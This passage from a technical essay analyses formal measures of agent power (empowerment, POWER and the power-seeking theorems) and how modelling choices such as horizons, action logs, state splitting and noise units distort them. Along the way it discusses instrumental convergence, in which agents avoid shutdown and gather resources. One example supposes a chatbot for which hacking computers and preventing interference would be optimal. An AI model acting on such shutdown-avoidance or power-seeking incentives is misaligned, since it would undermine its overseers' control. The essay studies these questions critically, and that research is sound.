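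Softening therefore fixes a real defect but adds modelling choices. The modeller must set n, m and the number of sequences to keep, and Anthony and colleagues suggest that the number to keep rarely has a "correct" value. The method also needs an assumption about how the agent will behave during the m extra steps. It treats all continuations as equally likely when it groups sequences, but weights them by how much they contribute to channel capacity when it picks the best sequence from a group. A variant that uses equal weights throughout needs less computation but usually forecasts less accurately. POWER's discount rate is also a soft horizon, with no cut-off, and it still reverses the order of A and B.

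### Power to do what, by when

None of this makes the horizon arbitrary if the question comes with a deadline. Compare a medical student in her final year with a shop assistant who has some savings. Over the next month, the shop assistant may have more options: she can travel, move house or change jobs. Over ten years the student probably has more. There is no contradiction, because "who can do more this month?" and "who can do more in ten years?" are different questions. In the same way, the two rankings of A and B are both correct, and neither is an artefact. (A deadline in days fixes n only once someone has decided how long a step lasts.)

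The choice of horizon is open to criticism when neither the question nor the agent determines it. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon n, and Anthony and colleagues typically keep n below 6 when they compute empowerment over all sequences. If an analyst stops at five steps because six would take too long to compute, and the ranking would change at six, the published ranking depends more on the computing limit than on the agent.

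The agent itself might supply the horizon, as its body was supposed to supply the sensor. Anthony thinks that many situations have a natural horizon, and that an organism's mental abilities probably set its horizon. He also says that different tasks call for different horizons and that a good value is hard to know in advance. Tying the horizon to mental abilities is reasonable for a measure meant to guide the organism's own behaviour, since an animal cannot act on options it cannot foresee. But how far an agent looks ahead can differ from how far its actions reach. For example, someone at B who never thinks beyond the next step will still be in front of ten rooms after taking it.

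This matters when two agents plan over different horizons. Suppose a one-step planner is at B and a two-step planner is at A. If each counts over its own horizon, the one-step planner has 0 bits and the two-step planner has 1.58. If they swap places, the one-step planner has 1.58 bits and the two-step planner has 3.32, so both gain even though the rooms are the same.

Whether the first agent's gain is real depends on why it plans only one step. If it will be switched off after that step, it could never have used the ten rooms, and the exchange is a good one. If it is merely short-sighted, it has given up ten rooms for three, yet its measured power rises. Measuring people's power at their own planning horizon has the same weakness. Someone could lock a door five steps away from a person who plans three steps ahead, and that person's measured power would not fall.

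Using a common horizon removes this distortion, but someone still has to choose the horizon. Over one step, the exchange helps the first agent and harms the second, while over two steps the effects are reversed. Anthony suggests starting with the smallest n and increasing it only if the agent finds nothing it can influence. That rule would stop at one step at A and continue to two at B, so identical agents would end up with different horizons depending on where they stood. A safer practice is to compute the measure over a range of horizons and see whether the ranking changes. The open field scores higher than the small closed room at every horizon from two steps on, so choosing five steps or fifty makes no difference to which of them ranks higher.

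## An action log nobody reads

In the maze, empowerment became the same everywhere once the horizon was long enough for the agent to reach every cell. Salge and colleagues point out that a better sensor can flatten the map too, even at a short horizon. Suppose the sensor reports the agent's position and also every action the agent has taken. Two different action sequences then never produce the same reading, even if they end in the same cell. With k actions and n steps there are kⁿ sequences, so

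Eₙ(s) = log₂ kⁿ = n log₂ k

in every state s. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the world. Ten-step empowerment in the maze ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. With an action log it is 10 log₂ 5 ≈ 23.2 bits in every cell, and it would be 23.2 bits in a cell with walls on all four sides.

Channel capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of possible sensor readings. If one of these numbers is much larger than the other, capacity may reach the smaller limit in every state, which makes it the same everywhere. The number of sensor readings sets the limit in the maze over 100 steps, and the number of action sequences sets it with the action log. Salge and colleagues call both cases the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing, all-powerful gods have to act through avatars with limited knowledge and power. An empowerment map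 is only useful if the agent's sensing and acting have limits, and Salge and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

A simple remedy for empowerment is to leave the log out of the sensor, so that the log can stay in the world without affecting the result. POWER has no sensor to restrict, so everything in the state counts, whether or not anyone observes it.

### The unread blog

A forum user called Ofer turned this into an objection to POWER, using the example of a student who writes about every action they take on a blog with no readers, and a modeller who includes the blog's text in the state. Alex Turner, the first author of the POWER paper, quotes the objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, where he argues that the agent's encodings of states and actions determine the model.

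Without the blog, different routes can lead to the same state. A student who buys lunch and then posts a letter ends up in the same state as if they had posted the letter first. With the blog, the two orders lead to different states because the entries are in a different order. The state graph, which has an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it, therefore becomes a tree in which every state has one branch per action and the branches never meet.

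If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, POWER is equal throughout such a tree. To prove this, let W(s) = V(s; R, γ) − R(s), the best discounted reward the agent can collect after the current state. It satisfies

W(s) = γ max [R(s′) + W(s′)]

where the maximum runs over the k states s′ that can follow s. Now take any two states, s and t, and match each state below s with the one that the same further actions reach from t. The matching is one to one and preserves every arrow. The rewards below s and below t are independent draws from the same distribution, so W(s) and W(t) come from the same calculation on equally distributed numbers and have the same average. POWER is that average times (1 − γ)/γ, so it is the same at s and t.

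The proof assumes a tree that never ends. Ofer also applied the argument to finite trees in which the agent stays in its final state forever, but there it works only for comparing states with the same number of actions left. With uniform rewards, a final state has POWER 1/2, while a state one step earlier with two branches has 2/3. The objection still holds, because the options an agent compares at any moment are all equally far from the end.

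The proof also assumes a world without chance. Suppose each of two actions leads with equal probability to either of two final states of its own. The agent then chooses between two average rewards, and POWER is 37/60 ≈ 0.62, compared with 2/3 if each action led to a single final state. POWER is therefore still lower in states where actions have unreliable effects. Empowerment with a logging sensor is the same in every state, even in a noisy world, because the log records the actions exactly.

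### A corridor with a pit

A lot depends on whether the log ever stops. Suppose an agent takes two actions in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, with a pit at 0. It can move left or right, but a wall stops it from going right from cell 3, and it can never leave the pit.

From cell 2, two moves left take the agent into the pit, one move each way brings it back to cell 2, and two moves right leave it in cell 3. These three outcomes give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The pit has only one outcome, which gives 0 bits. For POWER, we assume the agent stays in its final state forever, each state's reward is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and γ is close to 1, so the state after the first action has almost no weight. POWER is then the expected value of the highest reward among the possible final states, which is 3/4 in cell 2 and 1/2 in the pit.

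| Start | No log | Log that never stops | Log that stops in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 0 bits, POWER 0.50 | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 | 0 bits, POWER 0.50 |
| Cell 1 | 1.58 bits, POWER 0.75 | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 | 1.58 bits, POWER 0.75 |
| Cell 2 | 1.58 bits, POWER 0.75 | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 |
| Cell 3 | 1.58 bits, POWER 0.75 | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 |

If the log never stops, it records the agent's attempts to move even in the pit. The four action sequences then lead to four different final states wherever the agent starts, so the pit scores as high as the corridor. If the log stops when the agent falls in, the pit scores 0 bits again. For every entry in the table, the number of bits equals goal-attainment power with one goal per final state, computed over the same two steps without discounting.

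The log that stops still distorts the ranking. Cells 1, 2 and 3 tie without a log, but with this one cell 1 ranks below the other two, because an agent that first steps left from there can't take a second action. The measure now depends on how long the agent will be able to act, not on what its actions achieve. If the corridor also had a sealed cell where the agent couldn't move but the log kept recording its attempts, an agent there would have 2 bits, the same as in cell 2. Likewise, if the robot from the first example had a log of its button presses, it would have 2 bits in the workshop, at the junction and even in the closet, where it can do nothing.

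Sometimes these 2 bits reflect real power. Suppose an implant records a paralysed patient's attempts to move. The patient can use the record to answer questions and ask for help if a nurse reads it, but gains nothing if nobody does. This difference also shows up in what the nurse does. A modeller can therefore leave the record out of the sensor or the goals and still capture its usefulness, as long as the horizon is long enough for the nurse to react and the sensor or the goals cover the nurse's actions.

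### Goals that ignore the log

Turner agreed that one can unroll any model in this way and that POWER under independent rewards is then equal in all states. He and Ofer disagreed about what this means for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Turner and colleagues' theorems about larger sets of options are a version of this idea, and they apply to many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. Ofer argued that a logger that affects nothing else cannot stop instrumental convergence from applying to a world.

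Turner answered by looking at the goals. Reward functions carried over from the original model to the one with the log still depend only on the agent's position. In the corridor, left-then-right and right-then-left produce different logs but the same reward, because both end in cell 2. With these reward functions, POWER is again 3/4 in cell 2 and 1/2 in the pit, even if the log never stops. The best policies are also unchanged, so any tendency to avoid the pit remains.

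POWER becomes flat only if the modeller draws an independent reward for every combination of position and log. A goal that ignores the log must give equal rewards to states that differ only in their logs. When rewards are drawn independently from a continuous range, two states have exactly the same reward with probability zero, so the goals that ignore the log have a combined probability of zero. "An independent reward for each state" therefore describes an entirely different population of goals once the modeller adds the log. Most goals in the new population are about the log, and an agent with such a goal has no particular reason to stay out of the pit. Turner concluded that POWER should be flat for these goals.

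The log changes POWER by changing which goals are considered, and someone who knows which goals they had in mind can undo the change. But this only works if there is an original model to carry the goals over from. An analyst who starts with a detailed description has to decide which parts of it agents are likely to care about. Ofer raised this point when he asked why the log should have a special status among all the other things in a complicated environment. The analyst could merge states that differ only in their log, since they otherwise behave alike, but doing so assumes that nobody's goals concern the log.

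Ofer suggested weighting reward functions by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues them, which would favour simple ones. Turner was willing to use such a distribution in POWER but doubted it would have the effect Ofer wanted. A reward function that gives 1 if the log begins with a certain sequence of actions, and 0 otherwise, is simple and makes that sequence optimal. Without a log, it is much harder to reward an arbitrary sequence. Turner challenged Ofer to find a reward function over the states of Pac-Man whose best policy, at a discount rate close to 1, starts by circling the level counterclockwise.

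Ofer replied that very few of the goals that depend on the log are simple. A table that assigns a reward of 0 or 1 to every sequence of 20 left-or-right moves has 2²⁰ entries, more than a million, and most such tables have no shorter description, so a preference for simplicity would give each of them a tiny weight. But some log-based goals are simple, including the ones Turner had described, and neither he nor Ofer worked out how much weight these would get compared with simple goals about the rest of the world.

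### Cameras, boxes and reversible physics

Turner also objected to the log itself, because it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been blown up, which no ordinary object does. Ofer had proposed a security camera as a realistic substitute. It would film the robot's movements, and the video would be part of the state. Turner answered that once the robot is destroyed, its choices no longer affect the video, so the usual reasons for avoiding destruction apply. The camera is therefore like a log that stops recording once the agent is in the pit. Ofer accepted that in models where an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, POWER should generally track whether the agent keeps that ability.

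Ofer's next example was a robot whose actuators can only affect the inside of a box. If the box is a small enough part of the world, being stuck there is practically as bad as being destroyed. But the robot's movements leave traces inside the box, so the state still records them, as in the sealed cell. Ofer has the stronger case here, because a measure of power should capture both the difference between living and dead agents and the difference between free and imprisoned ones, and Turner's reply preserves only the first.

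The same problem can arise in a model of a chatbot. Suppose a sales chatbot talks to one customer, and the state consists of all the text either of them has written. If the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window, the chatbot can always add another message, and POWER is constant. If the state excludes those messages, closing the window has the same effect as falling into the pit.

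Turner saw no problem with the constant value. Nothing in that model can increase or reduce the chatbot's ability to produce text, so it has the same structure as a model in which an agent fills one blank slot after another. If taking over the world were optimal for most goals in the chatbot's model, it would also have to be optimal for most goals in the blank-slot model, which is absurd. Ofer was thinking of a chatbot that maximises the customer's payments, for which hacking computers and preventing interference might well be optimal. Turner could accept this, because instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals and Ofer's example concerned only one. But a developer who intends to train the chatbot to maximise payments needs to know what is optimal for that particular goal, and can't learn this from a POWER value averaged over all possible texts.

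Ofer also argued that unrolling occurs even without a separate log if every reachable state reveals the agent's complete sequence of past actions. A model that tracks the location of every atom may well meet this condition, since walking left and then right leaves different footprints from walking right and then left. Turner had blamed the flat result on "really weird modelling choices", but tracking the locations of atoms is not a weird choice. According to Ofer, any deterministic, time-reversible environment meets the condition, except where several actions cause the same transition.

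Recovering an agent's past actions from its current state requires more than the ability to undo each action. On a ring of cells, the agent can undo any move, but left-then-right and right-then-left end in the same cell, so an observer cannot tell from the position which the agent chose. To recover the past, every state must have only one possible predecessor. This is impossible in a finite world where the agent always has two actions with different effects. The N states then have 2N transitions out of them, but these can lead to only N states, so at least one state has two predecessors.

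A finite world can therefore store the agent's past only until it runs out of states. After n choices between two actions, it needs 2ⁿ states to tell all the sequences apart. The corridor has only four states and already can't do this after two actions. A room described atom by atom has so many states that the limit hardly matters over any practical horizon. This makes POWER under independent rewards most informative in small grid worlds, where Ofer agreed that it may match the intuitive idea of power well, and means that adding accurate physical detail to a deterministic world can make the measure less informative.

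### Goals over states and goals over histories

Turner later compared three kinds of goals in a world where an agent watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, its later actions do not change the image, but if it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control. The table compares these two opening moves for a four-pixel image and ten more actions after the first, assuming each possible outcome has an independently drawn value.

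| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of goals that favour pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state (the image and whether the agent has control) | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Every image along the way | 1 | 1,048,576 | over 99.9999% |
| Every image and every action | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 50% |

The ten remaining flips can follow any of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, but these lead to only 8 of the 16 possible final images, because ten flips always change an even number of pixels overall. If the goal depends on all the images, each sequence counts as a separate outcome while the agent has control, since every flip is visible. Once the agent loses control, the images stop changing, so all sequences produce the same images and count as different outcomes only if the goal also depends on the actions.

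The corridor shows the same pattern. A goal about the final position corresponds to having no log. A goal about the positions the agent passes through corresponds to the log that stops in the pit, because both distinguish exactly the same sequences, four from cell 2 and one in the pit. A goal that also depends on the actions corresponds to the log that never stops. Recording everything the agent sees makes keeping control more attractive, but recording its actions as well removes the attraction completely, so adding detail does not push the result steadily in one direction.

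Turner proves the tie in the last row of the table without assuming independent values. If pixel 2 is the better opening move for a goal, swapping the values of all the histories that begin with pixel 2 with those of the corresponding histories that begin with pixel 1 gives a goal for which pixel 1 is better by the same amount. This pairs every goal that favours one pixel with a goal that favours the other, so neither group can be in the majority. Turner writes that the best behaviour for a typical goal of this kind looks like "random twitching".

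He then extended the comparison from utility functions to preferences. An agent has coherent preferences, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, if its choices between uncertain prospects satisfy axioms that guarantee some utility function represents those preferences. Relabelling the outcomes in coherent preferences relabels the utility function in the same way, so reshuffling either one gives the same proportions. If we know only that an agent has coherent preferences over states or over its observations, we therefore have some reason to expect it to keep its options open. But if its preferences are over complete histories of actions and observations, we can infer nothing from their coherence about what it will do.

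Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the POWER paper, had already noted that any behaviour maximises some utility function over such histories. A robot that constantly twitches, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to each twitch and 0 to any other action. In a note added in 2023, Turner called his comparison of the three kinds of goals technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real AI systems do not follow optimal policies and reward functions are not their goals.

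## One game-over screen counted as many

An action log multiplies states throughout a model, but a modeller can also multiply a single state. Turner discusses an example from Pac-Man. The player is at a junction where turning left means running into the red ghost and turning right means getting away. Death ends the game, so with a discount rate close to 1, most reward functions make it optimal to turn right. If the game-over screen were really a million different states that look alike to us, turning left would give the player a million choices about where to end up, and most reward functions would make dying optimal.

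### One, three and nine end states

Suppose turning left leads to one end state and turning right leads to three. The player stays in an end state forever, and the discount rate is so close to 1 that only the end state matters. Each end state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. The best of the four is therefore equally likely to be any of them, and turning right is optimal with probability 3/4.

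If the modeller splits the game-over state into nine, only three of the twelve end states are on the right, and the probability that turning right is optimal falls to 3/12 = 1/4. With m game-over states, it is 3/(3 + m). With a million, turning right is optimal for about three reward functions in a million.

If the nine states must share one reward, there are only four independent draws, and the probability returns to 3/4. POWER changes in the same way, because it is again k/(k + 1) for a choice among k end states with separate uniform rewards.

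| What turning left leads to | Probability that right is optimal | POWER after turning left | POWER after turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game-over state | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Nine, with separate rewards | 1/4 | 9/10 | 3/4 |
| Nine, with one shared reward | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Nine, with separate rewards, but chance picks one | 31/36 ≈ 0.86 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In the last row, the player cannot steer towards a particular game-over state and gets the average of nine rewards. That average is rarely very high, so turning right is optimal even more often than with a single game-over state. Splitting a state therefore raises measured power only if the model also lets the agent choose among the resulting states.

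Reshuffling the rewards doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the colours of the robot's lamp. The nine game-over states contain a copy of the three end states on the right, so the theorem now favours turning left.

### Whose encoding?

Turner once accepted this objection but came to think it was wrong. An agent trained in the real world has an interface that gives it states in one encoding, such as game screens, and takes its actions in another, such as numbered buttons. If what the agent sees next depends only on the current screen and its latest action, the two encodings and the rules of the game determine the whole MDP. Anyone who proposes that there are five googolplex game-over states, the number Turner uses, is therefore making a claim about the encoding and about whether someone could in theory specify reward functions that tell all those states apart. Turner points out that this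 claim is testable and false.

A count of a googolplex states is easy to refute. An encoding of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ states, so distinguishing a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A count of a million can't be refuted this way, because a million states need only 20 bits.

Suppose a player who dies can type three initials onto the game-over screen, as on some arcade machines. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible screens, the player controls which one appears, and the encoding records it. If turning right still leads to three end states, it is optimal for about 0.02% of reward functions. This count passes Turner's test, but it is a poor guide to whether a Pac-Man player will avoid ghosts, because hardly any goal that someone would give such a player assigns unrelated rewards to the 17,576 sets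 of initials.

Adam Shimi, who commented on Turner's post, agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. He accepted that the world largely fixes the model once someone has chosen the interface, but the subjectivity then lies in that choice. His example was a Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. In this version, each turn leads to a single end state, so turning right is optimal only half the time and POWER is 1/2 on both sides.

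Shimi thought practical needs rule out both extremes, because good play requires more than three states and a usable model has to leave out the blog that nobody reads. He expected the models between these extremes to be mostly similar and to lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, likewise called the choice of states "an art performed by human designers".

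Shimi also worried that if the only way to find out which model is correct is to see what optimal agents do, the theory is useless to someone who wants to avoid building a power-seeking agent. Turner answered that nobody has to run an agent, because the encodings and the world's dynamics are enough to tell which model is correct.

On the choice of interface, Turner replied that he did not need a single correct one. To forecast what future agents will do, one lists the encodings that developers might use, gives each a probability, chooses a distribution of reward functions for each, and works out what the theory predicts. For instance, if developers use the single game-over state with probability 0.8 and the nine separate ones with probability 0.2, turning right is optimal with probability

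0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.65

With the probabilities reversed, the result is 0.35. Turner found it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but he did not claim this.

This is a good answer for AI systems, because someone will eventually write down their interface and others can check it. Forecasting still takes judgement, and forecasters who disagree about future designs will get different numbers, but they can later observe what the designs turned out to be. A person or a government has no specification to look up and no developer whose choice one could predict, so an analyst can't use this answer to decide whether to split one of their possible futures into nine.

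### Goals that see only some features

Turner later dropped the assumption that any state can receive any reward. He pointed out that in practice developers reward things they can observe, such as Pac-Man eating dots or a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A reward function that gives unrelated values to a trillion states is practically impossible to specify. He therefore looked at goals that depend only on certain features of a state, with a weight for each feature.

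In one of his examples, an agent can go left, where both end cells show a triangle, or right, where three end cells show circles and stars. With an independent reward for every cell, right is optimal with probability 3/5. If the reward depends only on the shape, with one weight each for triangles, circles and stars, the probability rises to 2/3 because the second triangle cell no longer counts separately.

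The same approach fixes the Pac-Man example if the relevant features are known. If goals distinguish one kind of death and three kinds of survival, moving right is optimal with probability 3/4, however many game-over states the model contains. If goals depend only on whether the player is alive, the probability is 1/2, as in Shimi's model. If they also depend on the initials, and each set of initials has a separate value, the probability falls back to about 0.02%. Turner himself notes that a feature list recording only survival or death can reduce odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of surviving to even odds.

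Reshuffling the weights also has limits that reshuffling rewards over states did not. Suppose the features are an agent's two coordinates, and it can go left to cells where both are negative or right to cells where both are positive. An agent with only positive weights goes right and one with only negative weights goes left, and swapping the two weights changes neither choice. The theorem then can't be used to determine which way the agent would go under most goals.

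In Turner's version for StarCraft, a strategy game, an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of its resources at the end of the game will gather resources if at least one weight is positive. If all the weights are negative, it will throw its resources away, and losing then won't affect its reward. Whether such agents tend to seek power by accumulating resources therefore depends on which weights developers might plausibly choose.

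He states the general condition as a requirement on the set of plausible goals. Whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller set of options, swapping the outcomes so that it favours the larger set must produce another plausible goal. If the requirement is met, the tendency towards the larger set still holds. Otherwise the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

This is an improvement because it replaces a count of states, which may include any amount of irrelevant detail, with a question about what agents might want. The analyst still needs a list of features, though, and can split a feature as easily as a state. An AI system's reward specification supplies such a list, but the trained system may care about features that are not on it.

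### Chords, cars and other things that people count

The principle of indifference in probability theory, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, has the same difficulty. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely.

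POWER with independent rewards applies the same kind of indifference to goals, since every end state is equally likely to be the best one. The result therefore depends on what counts as one end state, just as the answer to Bertrand's problem depends on how the random chord is chosen.

Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, proved that this problem is very hard to avoid. They call a method of reasoning representation dependent if it can give different answers for two descriptions of the same situation. People had often criticised one method, the principle of maximum entropy, for this. But Halpern and Koller showed that any method of probabilistic inference that avoids representation dependence and also ignores irrelevant information can do little more than draw conclusions that follow logically from the information it is given.

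Halpern and Koller's theorem is about inference, not power, but it is relevant to anyone who knows nothing about an agent's goals and still wants to say that the agent will probably turn right. Logic alone does not imply this, so the analyst has to rely on an assumption that depends on how the situation is described. They also found that independence of representation conflicts with even a weak default assumption of independence, and POWER usually treats rewards as independent by default. As a compromise, they propose methods whose answers stay the same under a restricted class of changes in description.

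Economists ran into this problem when measuring freedom of choice. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu considered three conditions for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer. All sets with only one option offer equal freedom. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone. And adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other. Each condition sounds reasonable, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is by the number of options.

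Counting options mismeasures freedom when some of them are nearly the same. The first condition implies that a traveller who can only take a train has as much freedom as one who can only take a red car. If both can also take a blue car, the third condition implies that they still have equal freedom, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of car. Someone who rejects this result has to say how different two options must be before they count separately.

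When outcomes are certain, all three measures of power rank choices by this same kind of count, so they count the nine game-over states separately, like nine colours of the same car.

### What philosophers conclude about the theorems

Turner and colleagues' results, and others that build on them, are known as power-seeking theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) uses state splitting to argue against predicting AI behaviour from these theorems. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down permanently. Shutdown is a single state, so the theorem favours the rooms. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

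If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in each room, so the theorem now favours Dreamland. Suppose the agent can stay in any of 18 states in Dreamland, but only two in the better room. With independent rewards and almost no discounting, Dreamland beats that room with probability 18/20, whereas the single shutdown state beat it with probability 1/3.

Thorstad considers two possible replies and sees a problem with each. One can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would easily remedy the danger. Or one can say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the states in Dreamland as much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but he argues that it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

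The second reply has a smaller drawback if one counts features instead of states. If all of Dreamland shares one value, it counts once, like shutdown, and the rooms still count for more as long as they offer several things that agents could value differently. But that condition is an assumption about what agents value. The theorem doesn't establish it, and Thorstad is right that it needs a separate argument.

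He makes a similar point with a moral example. An agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we reshuffle the values of the four actions in every possible way, helping has the highest value in only a quarter of cases. Listing more ways to harm her would reduce that share, but a small share gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that reshuffling values tells us little about any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even if most reshufflings of its values would lead it to choose something else. The reshufflings matter only if developers could easily have produced agents with the reshuffled values by accident. Applying Turner's condition on plausible goals requires much the same information.

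In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and uses decision theory to work out what follows. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. Thorstad's summary adds a third bias, towards keeping options open. Gallow does not conclude that agents tend to seek power over people. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

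One response, *The Veto Variable* (2026), avoids random goals. It treats human override as a hindrance to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive to avoid it from premises about the agent's persistence. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its magnitude is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers the strongest reply, because its central result doesn't depend on counting options. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that an agent can bring about from it. One situation gives strictly more power than another if its set contains every lottery in the other set and at least one more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with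 more power, assuming that no outcome is more likely than any other to have a given value, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that agents almost never value all outcomes equally.

Splitting outcomes can weaken this tendency but cannot reverse it. Suppose a Pac-Man player who turns right can still reach every game-over state later, as well as three other end states, and the delay doesn't matter. Suppose also that each end state is equally likely to be the best one. If one of those three is best, the player turns right. Otherwise the turns are equally good and the player picks one at random. With one game-over state, the probability of turning right is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. With nine, it is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, and it stays above 1/2 however many there are.

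Containing a copy of some options is a weaker condition than containing the options themselves. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is a copy of the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is an extra option. But compared with going up, both only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so the extra option doesn't make going down any more likely.

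Tarsney acknowledges that containment is very demanding, because most choices close off something that another choice would have left open. This is true even in Pac-Man if the game-over screen shows the state of play at the moment of death. A player who escapes now and dies later gets a different screen, so neither turn leaves open every outcome that the other does. He expects his results to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

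## A pendulum: noise, units, bins and motor strength

A modeller has to add distinctions to turn one game-over screen into nine, but a pendulum already has infinitely many possible states because its angle and speed can take any value in a continuous range. The push from its motor can also take any value in a continuous range, so counting distinguishable outcomes gives infinity.

Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and its sensor reports exactly that number. With one decimal place, the agent can produce ten different readings. Each further place multiplies that by ten, which adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A real number has no limit on its decimal places, so empowerment is infinite. It is still infinite if the sensor reading is only a thousandth of the chosen number, so an agent whose actions barely matter has the same empowerment as one whose actions matter a great deal. Computers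 store numbers with finite precision, but Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment in a simulation can still be as high as the logarithm of the number of action sequences, which is what an action log gives.

A useful finite number requires added noise, which makes nearby outcomes hard to tell apart. It also requires a limit on the strength of the actions, because an agent with unlimited strength could space its outcomes too far apart for any amount of noise to blur them.

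### Rounding to whole numbers

A cruder method is to sort the readings into bins and count the bins. Salge and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding. If the modeller rounded down instead, the agent would have 1 bit at 1.0 and 0 bits at 1.5.

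The difference would be real if the agent's own sensor reported only whole numbers. Otherwise it is an artefact, which smaller bins only partly fix. Smaller bins need many more samples, and if most bins hold one sample or none, the calculation overestimates the information. With extremely small bins, every action gets its own bin and empowerment is the same everywhere.

In *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) divided a pendulum's angle into 36 bins and varied the number of bins for its speed. With no speed bins, the empowerment map was little more than a sine wave. Two speed bins, one for each direction, added some structure. With 20, the map looked similar to one computed without any bins.

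### Noise and the unit of length

Now suppose the sensor adds a random error that follows a bell curve (Gaussian noise) with variance N, and the average squared action may not exceed P. The capacity is then

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

Communication engineers call P the power of the signal, but here it is only a limit on the strength of the agent's moves. For an agent on a line, let P be 0.04 square metres, so typical moves are 0.2 metres, and let the sensor have a typical error of 0.1 metres, so N = 0.01. The agent then has ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits at both position 1.0 and position 1.5.

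In centimetres, the typical move is 20 and the typical error is 10. The ratio P/N is still 4, so the capacity is still 1.16 bits. But if a modeller sets the noise variance to 1 whatever the unit, the calculated capacity is ½ log₂ 1.04 ≈ 0.03 bits in metres and ½ log₂ 401 ≈ 4.32 bits in centimetres.

Changing units can also reverse a ranking if the sensor reports two different kinds of quantity. Suppose an agent can typically change a pendulum's angle by 3 radians in one state, and its speed by 2 radians per second in another. With a noise variance of 1 for both readings, the first state has 1.66 bits and the second has 1.16. If the modeller now measures time in minutes but keeps both noise variances at 1, the change in speed becomes 120 radians per minute. The second state then has 6.91 bits, while the first still has 1.66.

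Salge and colleagues divide each reading by the standard deviation of its noise. This makes the noise variance 1 without changing the capacity, and it is harmless if someone has measured the noise. A simulation without noise has none to measure, so setting the variance to 1 makes the typical error one of whatever unit the programmer used. The pendulum experiment in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) uses noise with variance 1 on an angle in radians, which is a typical error of 57 degrees. If the angle had been in degrees, the same rule would have given a typical error of about one degree.

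Where the noise enters also matters. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that random disturbances of the motor pass through the same dynamics as the agent's pushes, so a state that amplifies the pushes also amplifies the disturbances. They therefore consider sensor noise essential for comparing states.

### Sharing strength between channels

The pendulum has two readings, angle and speed, and the agent influences both with a sequence of pushes. For small pushes, the effect on the final readings is roughly linear, so a matrix can describe it. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, regroups the pushes into combinations that each affect only one combination of readings. Each pair is a separate channel with its own squared gain over noise, gᵢ, which expresses how strongly the channel amplifies a push relative to the noise. The total capacity is

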